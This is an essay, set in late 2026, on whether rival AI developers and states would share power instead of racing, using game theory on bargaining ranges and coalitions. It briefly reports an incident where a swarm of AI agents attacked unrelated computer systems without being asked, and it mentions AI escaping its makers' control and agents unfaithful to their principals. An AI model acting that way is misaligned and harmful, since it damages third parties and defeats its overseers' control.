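# When rival AI developers would share power rather than race for dominance

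## What it means to share a victory

Four American companies and several Chinese ones are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). At the end of 2026, none of these frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest level of capability, is far ahead of the rest. Each has to choose between trying to win alone, at the risk of losing everything to a rival that gets there first, and settling for a lasting share of the power and wealth that advanced AI may bring, provided that its rivals do the same. The governments in Washington and Beijing face much the same choice on a larger scale. Game theorists and political scientists have studied such choices for decades in board games, civil wars and arms races, and most of the ideas for thinking about the AI case come from their work.

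### The developers and how close they are

Anthropic and OpenAI lead other AI developers by a small margin. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of nine tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 46. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three of the tests, and five other models, including Kimi, split the other six.

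The ranking of leading models depends on the test and changes from month to month. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, with Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. By late November, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, topped that index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on tasks from chip design, finance, law and other fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

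SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is further behind. Its Grok 4.6 matched an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one index in August, according to the headline of iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026), but OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. In November, Musk said the coming Grok 4.8 could not beat Claude Opus 5.5, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). He expected Grok 5 to beat it, perhaps within two or three months. As of late 2025, the plan was to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026.

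Epoch AI found that Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

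The US and Chinese governments are separate parties from the companies because they can do things no company can. The United States restricts the export of advanced chips to China, and only a government can clear the legal obstacles to some agreements between competing companies. The Chinese government is in a weaker position on hardware. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, summarised research finding that China is more vulnerable than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

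AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision, may also become participants if companies and states let them negotiate. There could soon be a great many of them. The same issue of the *Brief* gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion, assuming they run on cheap models. An agent might not faithfully represent the party that sent it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

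### Four ways the contest can end

Each player faces four possible outcomes. In a *sole victory*, the player takes the whole prize, which is control over the most powerful AI and most of the wealth it produces. In a *shared victory*, which board-game players would call a draw, two or more rivals survive and each keeps a lasting part of the prize. In *defeat*, a rival wins outright and the player gets only what it has left, which economists might call a loser's payoff. In *common ruin*, nobody wins, for example because the AI escapes its makers' control or the race ends in a war that wrecks every side.

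These outcomes apply to individual players, not to the contest as a whole. If two of three companies strike a deal and shut out the third, those two share a victory and the third is defeated.

Defeat also comes in degrees, depending largely on who wins. An American company that loses to another American company still has its staff, its buildings and the protection of American courts. Losing to a hostile state could be much worse. Amodei ranks these outcomes the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first as one reason against stopping development. But he also sees danger in a company winning. In an earlier essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres, have the most expertise and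 reach up to hundreds of millions of users. A sole victory for a company could therefore be a defeat for the government that is supposed to regulate it.

In common ruin, unlike defeat, the front-runner loses too. A player who fears only defeat has every reason to hurry, but one who fears ruin may have a reason to slow down even while ahead. The results of formal models of AI races depend on the balance between these two fears.

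### Four things that rivals can share

People who call for sharing the gains of AI, or power over it, often have different arrangements in mind. Rivals can share control, so that each has a say in what happens. They can share proceeds, so that each gets some of the money. They can divide markets or domains, so that each has its own territory. Or they can agree on joint restraint, so that none goes faster than the others can accept. A party can have any one of these without the rest.

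In the computing business, one AI developer already earns money from its rivals without controlling them. Anthropic has agreed to rent chips from SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. A company that is behind in the race therefore collects a large part of what its rivals spend on competing, and nothing in the reported terms gives it a vote on how Anthropic trains or releases Claude. Its share in any victory is limited, though. SpaceX receives rent rather than a stake, so its payments would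 not grow if Anthropic won outright, and after an initial period either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice.

Rivals can share control without sharing proceeds, as they do in diplomacy. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, but the veto does not entitle it to any of the others' national income. An AI agreement might give several governments a veto over the training of very powerful models while the developers keep all the revenue. A *power-sharing settlement* is an agreement that guarantees each rival a share of control, through seats, vetoes, territory or forces of its own.

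In 1494, Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic and agreed to keep to their own sides, without setting up a common government or treasury. AI developers have a faintly similar division, though nobody agreed to it. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Such specialisation lasts only until the next release. Making it last would take an agreement, and American competition law makes it a crime for competitors to agree to divide customers or markets.

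Amodei proposes joint restraint under the name *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. (The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November, reported by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, was restraint by one company alone.) Agreeing to pacing does not commit developers to sharing a victory. In his September essay, Amodei argues that a coordinated version would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. If so, developers would finish later but in the same order, and the one that was going to win alone still might.

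### Some terms from game theory

A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. It need not be money. A developer that cares a lot about safety might rate a careful rival's victory almost as highly as its own, and that alone would change how it plays.

In this example, two developers, A and B, can each either race or hold back and settle for a share. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first in each pair.

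| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 45, 45 | 10, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

The total is largest when both hold back, because racing wastes money and adds danger. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The only equilibrium here is for both to race. If B holds back, A gets 70 by racing and 45 by holding back; if B races, A gets 30 by racing and 10 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. They end up with 30 each although both would prefer 45, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

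Now suppose a racer cannot get far ahead of a rival who holds back, perhaps because the rival copies its results within months, so the racer's payoff drops from 70 to 40. If one developer holds back, the other now does better by holding back too (45) than by racing (40), so both holding back becomes an equilibrium. Both racing is still an equilibrium as well, because a developer whose rival races gets 30 by racing and only 10 by holding back. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

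An *enforceable agreement* lets an outside party change the payoffs. If a court or regulator could fine a racer 30 points, then in the original table racing would earn 40 against a rival who holds back and 0 against one who races. Holding back would earn 45 and 10 in the same two cases, so it would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Courts might enforce such an agreement between companies in one country, although Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. No court can enforce a deal between the United States and China, so it would have to depend on what each could do to the other, or on what each would lose if the deal ended.

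A *coalition* is a group of players who coordinate their choices. With three or more players, a coalition need not include everybody, so two developers might share a victory by joining forces against a third.

### Is advanced AI a winner-take-all contest?

A *winner-take-all contest* gives one party the whole prize and the others little or nothing. Many people in the industry suspect that advanced AI is such a contest, mainly because AI has begun to speed up AI research. The developer with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner, then repeat the process. Amodei writes that this loop has been the main driver of much faster progress since about the summer of 2026. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had been waiting for. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*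 (2026) warned that capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to control them.

Acceleration matters because it widens the gap in capability even if followers stay the same number of months behind. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every *T* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead has a model 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the follower's. With a doubling time of 12 months, a six-month lead makes the leader's model about 1.4 times as capable. If research speeds up until the doubling time is three months, the same lead makes it four times as capable. At some point the difference might amount to a *decisive lead*, an advantage large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals together. The holder would also have to turn a better model into power over others, for instance by disabling their computers or outproducing them. That step is more speculative,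 because rivals would see some of it coming and states could resist with their armies.

The rivals are close, and the loop is running at several companies, but this is weaker evidence against a winner-take-all contest than it looks. Two candidates can finish an election one point apart and still only one of them takes office. Closeness counts against a winner-take-all contest only if it lasts, so nobody gets far enough ahead to shut the others out. The evidence of closeness also covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have something better in-house. A small lead can also make restraint harder. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near long enough to allow that without an international deal.

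Imitation is a better argument because it concerns what happens after someone gets ahead. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, Mantell and Stewart report. Stewart writes that prices for a given level of performance are falling faster than they did for any earlier transformative technology, so a laggard can soon buy cheaply what the leader spent heavily to reach first. In the October results from Artificial Analysis, however, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. That jump came with a new set of tests, most of them private, so the old tests may simply have understated the gap.

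Like imitation, shared suppliers strengthen the case against a winner-take-all contest, at least among American companies. Besides renting computing from SpaceXAI, Anthropic has long-term computing commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Google therefore competes with Anthropic but also profits when Anthropic grows. A supplier that crushes its rival loses a customer, though it could help crush that rival by withholding computing. Either party to the SpaceX deal can first give notice in January 2027, and Anthropic could lose the first block of chips by early April (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). American and Chinese developers have weaker ties because American policy is to keep the best chips out of China, so the case against a winner-take-all contest between them rests mostly on imitation.

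The record so far cannot settle the matter, because nearly all of it comes from years when people did most of the research. A better test would be whether the followers' lag shrinks as fast as the doubling time. If the lag stays at four or seven months while progress speeds up, the leader is pulling away.

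## When a share is worth more than a chance at everything

Even if advanced AI is a winner-take-all contest, rivals could agree beforehand to divide what the winner would have taken. A developer with a 30% chance of winning everything might prefer a guaranteed 30% share. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) worked out when two states should both prefer such a deal to war. His reasoning also applies to companies in a race.

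### Fearon's bargaining range

Fearon asks why wars happen at all, since war is costly and both sides would have been better off agreeing to the final settlement at the start. To explain a war, one has to show what kept the two sides from a deal they both would have preferred, not just that each expected to gain from fighting.

In his model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*. War costs A *c*A and B *c*B, measured relative to the value of the prize. A can therefore expect *p* − *c*A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*B. These amounts are their *reservation shares*, the smallest shares they would accept instead of fighting. The *bargaining range* is the set of divisions that give every party at least its reservation share. Here, those divisions give A between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. The range is as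 wide as the two costs added together, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The result assumes that the parties recognise there is one true probability of victory, that they don't prefer a gamble to a sure share equal to what the gamble would yield on average, and that they can divide the prize as finely as they like. Fearon thought none of these assumptions especially demanding for states. They are more demanding in a race for AI, where nobody knows the odds and some contestants may want control more than wealth.

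### Three developers and a risk of disaster

To fit an AI race, the model needs more players and a chance that everyone loses. Suppose that a developer has a chance *p* of winning if all of them race and no disaster happens. Racing adds a probability *d* of a disaster that leaves nobody with anything, and it costs the developer a private amount *c*. If the developer values shares in proportion to their size, its reservation share is

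*r* = (1 − *d*)*p* − *c*

When the developers agree on the odds, their chances of winning sum to 1. Their reservation shares then sum to 1 − *d* minus all the private costs. If racing carries any extra risk or cost, this total is less than 1, so some division must be acceptable to every developer.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have chances of winning of 50%, 30% and 20%, *d* is 10%, and *c* is 0.02 for each. A's reservation share is 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.43, B's is 0.25 and C's is 0.16. These add up to 0.84 of the prize, leaving a surplus of 0.16 to divide.

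Most of that surplus (0.10) comes from avoiding the disaster. Private costs matter only relative to the prize, so a computing bill of $120 billion counts as about 1% of a prize worth $10 trillion. *d* counts only the risk that racing adds. If the parties to a settlement still build the same systems at almost the same speed, the settlement is nearly as dangerous as a race, and the surplus nearly disappears.

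The odds determine how the surplus is divided, but they don't affect its size in this version. No developer would rather race alone against the rest than accept a deal inside the range, but such a deal can still fail if two of the developers could do better by allying against the third.

### When rivals overrate their chances

Now suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 60%, B at 45% and C at 35%. These estimates add up to 140%, so at least one of them is wrong. With the same risk and costs, the reservation shares rise to 0.52, 0.385 and 0.295. They sum to 1.20, so no division can satisfy all three.

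Mild optimism does no harm in this example, because the beliefs can sum to nearly 118% before the range vanishes. A greater danger would leave room for more optimism. If *d* were 25%, even the three overconfident developers would need a total of only 0.99. But they would all have to believe in the danger, and a developer that is overconfident about winning may also be overconfident about safety.

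Fearon borrows an argument from the economist John Harsanyi that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities. If parties disagree about the odds, either someone is reasoning badly or someone knows something the others do not. In the second case they could tell each other, but each has a motive to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. A weak party would make the same boast as a strong one, so the boast carries little information.

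AI developers have a lot of private information of this kind, especially about their unreleased models and the progress of their research. A developer could let a rival test an unreleased model, but that might reveal the developer's methods as well as the model's score.

Bargaining can itself correct the error. Fearon's later paper *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* contrasts two accounts of this. In the first, fully rational parties can learn the true odds from each other's offers, which should lead to a quick settlement. In the second, parties with more ordinary powers of reasoning may each think that only their own offers are serious, until fighting makes their expectations realistic. The paper also gives a reason for a party that is ready to settle to keep quiet. Accepting an offer that the other side can still withdraw reveals that the party might take an even worse deal. In an AI race,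 the counterpart of fighting is more racing, and by the time it has shown who is ahead, the developers have already run much of the risk that a deal was supposed to avoid.

Outsiders find it hard to tell overconfidence from bad luck. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay that discusses a race for AI among other contests, Brian Tomasik (2013) notes that the startup Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010. By 2012, its market value was below that offer. Groupon may have overrated its prospects, or it may have judged them correctly and been unlucky.

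### Diminishing returns

A party may not value shares in proportion to their size. To see how much this matters, we can leave out the disaster risk and private costs and return to agreed chances of 50%, 30% and 20%.

With *diminishing returns*, the first part of the prize is worth more than the last. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is half as good as all of it. A's gamble is worth 0.5, because A gets the full value half the time and nothing otherwise, so a certain share of 0.25 is just as good. B would settle for 0.09 and C for 0.04. These reservation shares sum to 0.38, which leaves 0.62 of the prize to divide, even though racing now uses no resources and is safe.

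In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) think that most actors have diminishing returns in wealth and that ordinary people probably have them in power too. They write that most people would rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. That is plausible for most people, but it may be less true of the heads of AI companies and governments, since many of them sought power.

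The research organisation Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a steeper case. The United States and China each have an even chance of a decisive lead. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both governments care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would therefore value a guaranteed 100 units as much as the gamble. A deal can match the gamble for both with 2% of the total, leaving 98% as surplus. (On this scale A, B and C would need only 1.2% of the prize between them.) Both governments would prefer an even split to the gamble as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

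As one side pulls ahead, there is less to gain from sharing. In Forethought's example, the surplus falls to 8.8% of the total at odds of 99 to 1. For the three developers with square-root values, it falls from 0.62 to 0.18 if the odds move to 90%, 7% and 3%. Nobody can predict which way the odds will move, but new information makes them more lopsided on average, so waiting is expected to destroy part of the surplus. The trailing side should be keenest to sign early. The leader has some reason to hold out, though the others can offer it a bigger share to sign now. This argument for signing early depends on diminishing returns. If parties value shares in proportion to their size, the surplus equals the avoided risk and costs, whatever the odds. An early deal also has to survive changes in strength over a longer period.

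All these figures are calculated as if losers get nothing, or almost nothing. If the winner instead left each loser 1% of the prize, a loser with square-root values would consider that worth a tenth of total victory. The three developers' reservation shares would then sum to 0.51 instead of 0.38. A developer with a reputation for generosity makes its rivals a little less eager to settle, because they have less to fear from losing to it.

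### A taste for dominance

Some parties may value the last part of the prize more than the first. If the value of a share is its square, half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. A's gamble is still worth 0.5, but A would now need a guaranteed share of 0.71 to match it. B would need 0.55 and C 0.45. Together, these shares add up to about 1.70 times the whole prize.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
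|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed odds, with risk and costs | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Overrated chances, with risk and costs | 0.52 | 0.385 | 0.295 | 1.20 |
| Diminishing returns, no risk or costs | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Taste for dominance, no risk or costs | 0.707 | 0.548 | 0.447 | 1.70 |

Danger alone would be unlikely to make such parties agree to share. The added risk of disaster would have to be about two-thirds before the smallest shares they would accept added up to no more than the whole prize.

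Fearon compares a leader with these preferences to a compulsive gambler, who will keep betting until he has lost the state. He doubts many leaders have been like that, though Hitler may have been an exception. Tomasik also thinks such agents are rare. His example is someone who believes the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and so would gamble for all the matter in the universe to build one enormous brain.

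Ordinary goals can also produce increasing returns. A developer that wants to set safety rules for the whole industry may get little from 30% of the computing power, because the owners of the other 70% will go on ignoring its rules. A state may find 49% of the world's military AI almost worthless if the owner of the other 51% can take it away. In such cases even a cautious party will gamble on getting everything rather than accept a share. These cases seem a more serious threat to a settlement than the occasional leader with strange tastes, such as Hitler.

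A deal can still be possible when one developer has a taste for dominance. If A has that taste while B and C have diminishing returns, the reservation shares sum to 0.84, so A can get a large enough share to agree without driving the others away. If any two of the three have a taste for dominance, the sum is above 1.2, and no split can satisfy everyone.

Three gamblers could still do better than racing by drawing lots, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and having the two losers stop. Each would keep the same chance of total victory as in a race, without the race's costs or risk of disaster. With the original risk and costs, the draw is worth 0.50 to A, compared with 0.43 for racing, and B and C also gain.

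After the draw, the losers have a reason to race anyway. If C wins, A gets nothing by honouring the result but has a gamble worth 0.43 if it races. Consolation prizes cannot solve this, because A would need 0.66 of the prize and B would need 0.50 to make honouring the result as good as racing, and together that is more than the whole prize. Somebody would have to be able to force the losers to stop, for instance by holding their computer chips. According to Fearon, Mafia dons have used lotteries to allot construction contracts among families and avoid costly wars. A family that loses one contract has a reason to respect the draw because it can hope to win the next, but a lottery for dominance over AI might happen only once.

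### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes seem impossible to share. Fearon mentions the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Two candidates could in principle have alternated as king, but he says that probably no one thought to propose this, and that it would have broken too many conventions to work domestically.

Fearon does not think indivisibility explains many wars. States usually disagree about several issues at once, so they can trade concessions. They can also pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Where neither trade nor payment works, a lottery or taking turns can provide a compromise. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that even an indivisible prize leaves a bargaining range. On his account,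 the real obstacle is a *commitment problem*, which the lottery among the three gamblers also has: a deal that all would accept today fails because a party will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

Control of the most capable AI system might be indivisible, since two owners cannot both make the final decision on how to use it. They could still divide the proceeds, or give each other vetoes over the most dangerous uses. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers developers that build one joint system and hold different amounts of equity in it.

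Money may be the wrong compensation when a party regards the prize as sacred. Tomasik notes that people often become less willing to compromise over a sacred value when offered money for it, citing Iran's nuclear programme as an example. They are more willing to concede one sacred value in return for another. A government that sees leadership in AI as its national destiny might refuse a share of the revenue but accept recognition as an equal.

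### Splitting the surplus

Developers who find a bargaining range still have to agree on who gets what inside it. In the original example, A needs 0.43, B 0.25 and C 0.16, which leaves 0.16 that they can quarrel over.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that economists still use as a benchmark. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, where each party's gain is the value it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one. If the parties value shares in proportion to their size, the gains have a fixed total, and their product is largest when the gains are equal. Each developer therefore gets its reservation share plus a third of the surplus, about 0.053. A gets 0.483, B gets 0.303 and C gets 0.213.

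A party that is more afraid of losing gets a smaller share. If we again leave out risk and costs, but C alone has diminishing returns, C would settle for 0.04 of the prize, while A and B still need at least 0.50 and 0.30. Nash's rule then gives A about 0.56, B 0.36 and C 0.09. C gets less than a tenth of the prize despite having a one in five chance of winning all of it. Every party therefore has an incentive to seem willing to gamble, just as it has an incentive to seem strong.

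Other rules are just as reasonable. Tomasik suggests giving each party a share roughly equal to its chance of winning. Here the shares would be 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which are also within the bargaining range. A does better under Tomasik's rule, while B and C do better under Nash's. If each party insists on the rule that gives it more, their claims add up to 1.017, and a dispute over less than 0.02 could lose them a surplus of 0.16.

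The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a reason why a party might refuse an unfair offer even when accepting would leave it better off. A negotiator that always refuses unfair offers is harder to exploit, so it may benefit from committing to refuse them, and different negotiators may commit to different ideas of fairness. People's ideas of fairness differ in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. University students' average offers are typically 42 to 48%, while average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57%. AI systems that separate companies have trained to negotiate might clash in the same way. More intelligence would not necessarily help them, since choosing a rule of fairness is itself a bargaining problem. The Center thinks the developers may find it easier to agree on a rule now, while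 they cannot tell which one will favour them.

### Trades between parties with different aims

So far we have assumed that the parties want the same thing, which means that more for A leaves less for someone else. When they want different things, each may get most of what it wants.

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for trade that differences in moral views make possible. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. The gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead, a charity they both like. The gain from cooperating is large enough that the trade can work even if both are quite overconfident about their own side. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each values the two political gifts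 together at $500 to their own side. They should still trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

Tomasik applies the same idea to a race for AI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 50 out of 100 to each. As a compromise, they could remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with insects and others that the ecologists care least about. Each side might rate that outcome at 60, even if it cares nothing about the other's cause.

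Parties give up even less in such deals when their aims are easy to satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could give everyone $40,000 a year. They argue that in a world that rich, raising a weak party's share from 0.1% to 10% may matter much less than raising it from nothing to 0.1%. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a more extreme example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They suggest that people with ordinary ideas of a good life could have the whole Milky Way and utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible could have every other galaxy they can reach, which would give both groups nearly everything they hoped for.

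That works because one of the groups stops wanting more once it has enough. If both want every galaxy, and value the last as much as the first, they usually have little to trade. They might find a use of resources that serves both aims, such as a society of beings who are both blissful and wise, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this unlikely when each side has very particular ideas about what is best. Similar aims can make trade harder. Two people who care most about worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The leading AI companies look more like the two worshippers, because they want the same chips, researchers and customers, and each wants to be first.

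A trade also requires trust that the other side is giving something up. Ord distinguishes trust that a partner will keep its promise from trust that it would not have done the same thing without the trade. Inspections can help with the first kind of trust but not much with the second. For example, an AI developer might sell its rivals a three-month delay in releasing a model that it could not have finished within those three months anyway.

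Threats can make bargaining leave a developer worse off than if no bargaining had been possible. In the original example, suppose A can threaten to damage C if talks fail, without harming itself, so that racing is worth only 0.06 to C instead of 0.16. Under Nash's rule, A's share rises from 0.483 to 0.517, B's rises from 0.303 to 0.337 although B did nothing, and C's falls from 0.213 to 0.147. C now accepts less than the 0.16 it could have expected from a race without the threat.

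If C refuses and A carries out the threat, A causes damage and nobody gains. In Forethought's essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even a small share of resources spent on such threats could wipe out much of the benefit of trade, especially if creating suffering takes fewer resources than creating enough good to make up for it. They also doubt that the parties would necessarily agree on a legal system to prevent threats, or that it would last if they did.

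## Which coalitions of rivals hold together

A deal among three developers can give each of them more than it expects from racing and still fail, because two of them may do even better by joining against the third. In the earlier example, Nash's rule gave A 48.3% of the prize, B 30.3% and C 21.3%. Suppose that any two developers working together are sure to beat the third, and that the contest still carries a 10% risk of disaster. A and B could then expect 90% of the prize between them, compared with 78.6% under the deal, so both could gain by dropping C. A and C could gain even more by dropping B, and B and C would gain the most by dropping A.

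### An empty core

The *core* is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by breaking away. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 of "final settlements". Depending on the game, the core may contain many divisions, one, or none.

If three players compete for a prize worth 1, any two of them can take all of it, and a player alone gets nothing, then every division of the prize gives some pair a reason to break away. Let the shares of players A, B and C be *a*, *b* and *c*. A and B have no reason to break away only if *a* + *b* is at least 1, because they could take that much together. For the same reason, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* must each be at least 1. Adding the three conditions gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to add up to at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide.

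Bargaining in such a game can go round in circles. A and B agree to take half each. C then offers B 0.6 and keeps 0.4. A now has nothing, so it offers C half. That leaves B with nothing, and B can start again with an offer to A.

Players who look ahead might stop sooner. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *The Core*, part of their game theory textbook, point out that the definition of the core treats any breakaway as "the end of the story" and ignores what others do next. B might turn down C's offer of 0.6 because A could then win C over. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, looked for sets of divisions in which no group can use one division in the set to upset another, but some group can use a division in the set to upset any division outside it. In one such set, two players split the prize equally and the third gets nothing. In another, one player gets a fixed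 share of less than half, perhaps by custom, while the other two bargain over the rest.

When the core is empty, one player may be shut out rather than all three bargaining endlessly. Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, studied games without side payments, looking for agreements that survive defections by groups as well as individuals. If the core is empty, only a two-player coalition can form. Under a condition that guarantees a non-empty core, all three players join and agree on a division in the core, except where some are indifferent.

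### How much a fight has to destroy

Fighting usually destroys some of the prize. If a fraction *k* of it disappears when two players attack the third, the pair has only 1 − *k* to share. For a peaceful division to be stable, each pair's shares must then add up to at least 1 − *k*. Adding the three conditions as before gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − *k*), so *k* must be at least 1/3. At exactly 1/3, equal sharing is the only stable division.

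Any division is stable if nobody gets more than *k*. A and B, for example, are content as long as C has no more than *k*, because they then already have at least 1 − *k* between them. If a fight would destroy 40% of the prize, shares of 40%, 35% and 25% are stable, but 50%, 30% and 20% are not. The deal at the start of this section gives A 48.3%, so it is stable only if a fight would destroy at least that much of the prize.

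Sharing is easier to sustain when an attack requires nearly everyone to take part. With four players, any three of whom can take everything, equal sharing is stable if a fight would destroy at least a quarter of the prize. With five players, any three of whom can take everything, a fight would have to destroy at least two-fifths.

Rules can also make a division stable, though not necessarily fair. *The Core*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, considers four parties that vote on how to divide $100 million. Under the original voting rule, the core is empty, so no division is stable. With an 80% majority rule, every winning coalition has to include both A and B, and any division of the whole sum between those two is in the core. C and D get nothing because, although A and B need one of them, either would accept very little to avoid being the one left out.

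### Riker's size principle

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that winning coalitions shrink to the smallest size that can still win. His argument assumes that the losers lose whatever the winners gain, that players know each other's strengths, and that they can offer each other rewards for joining. Adding an unnecessary ally then means taking from fewer losers and dividing the gains among more winners. Riker expected larger coalitions when players were unsure how much strength they needed.

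If three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, Riker's principle suggests that the two weaker players will join against the strongest, because their combined power of 7 is the smallest of any winning coalition.

The argument assumes that 3 and 4 will keep their bargain after they win. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, considers this assumption the mistake in applying Riker's theory to states, because no court can enforce agreements among allied states. Once 5 is gone, 4 is stronger than 3 and can take the whole prize.

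### Allies who can turn on each other

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models this danger. Each player has a fixed amount of power, which the paper compares to guns, and a group's power is the sum of its members'. A group with more than half of all power can eliminate everyone else. Its members then divide the prize in proportion to their power, because no promise to divide it differently would bind them once they ruled. Eliminated players never return, and the winners can go on to eliminate each other.

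To rule, a coalition needs a majority of all the power and must be *self-enforcing*, which means that no subgroup has both the power and the incentive to break away and rule alone. A single player is always self-enforcing. A larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing coalition within it holds a majority of the whole coalition's power. Subgroups that aren't self-enforcing are no threat, because the members who would be excluded next refuse to join them. One can therefore identify the self-enforcing coalitions by starting with single players and working up to larger groups.

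If several coalitions pass both tests, the ruling coalition is the one with the least total power, because any two majorities have at least one member in common, and that member gets a larger share in the weaker coalition.

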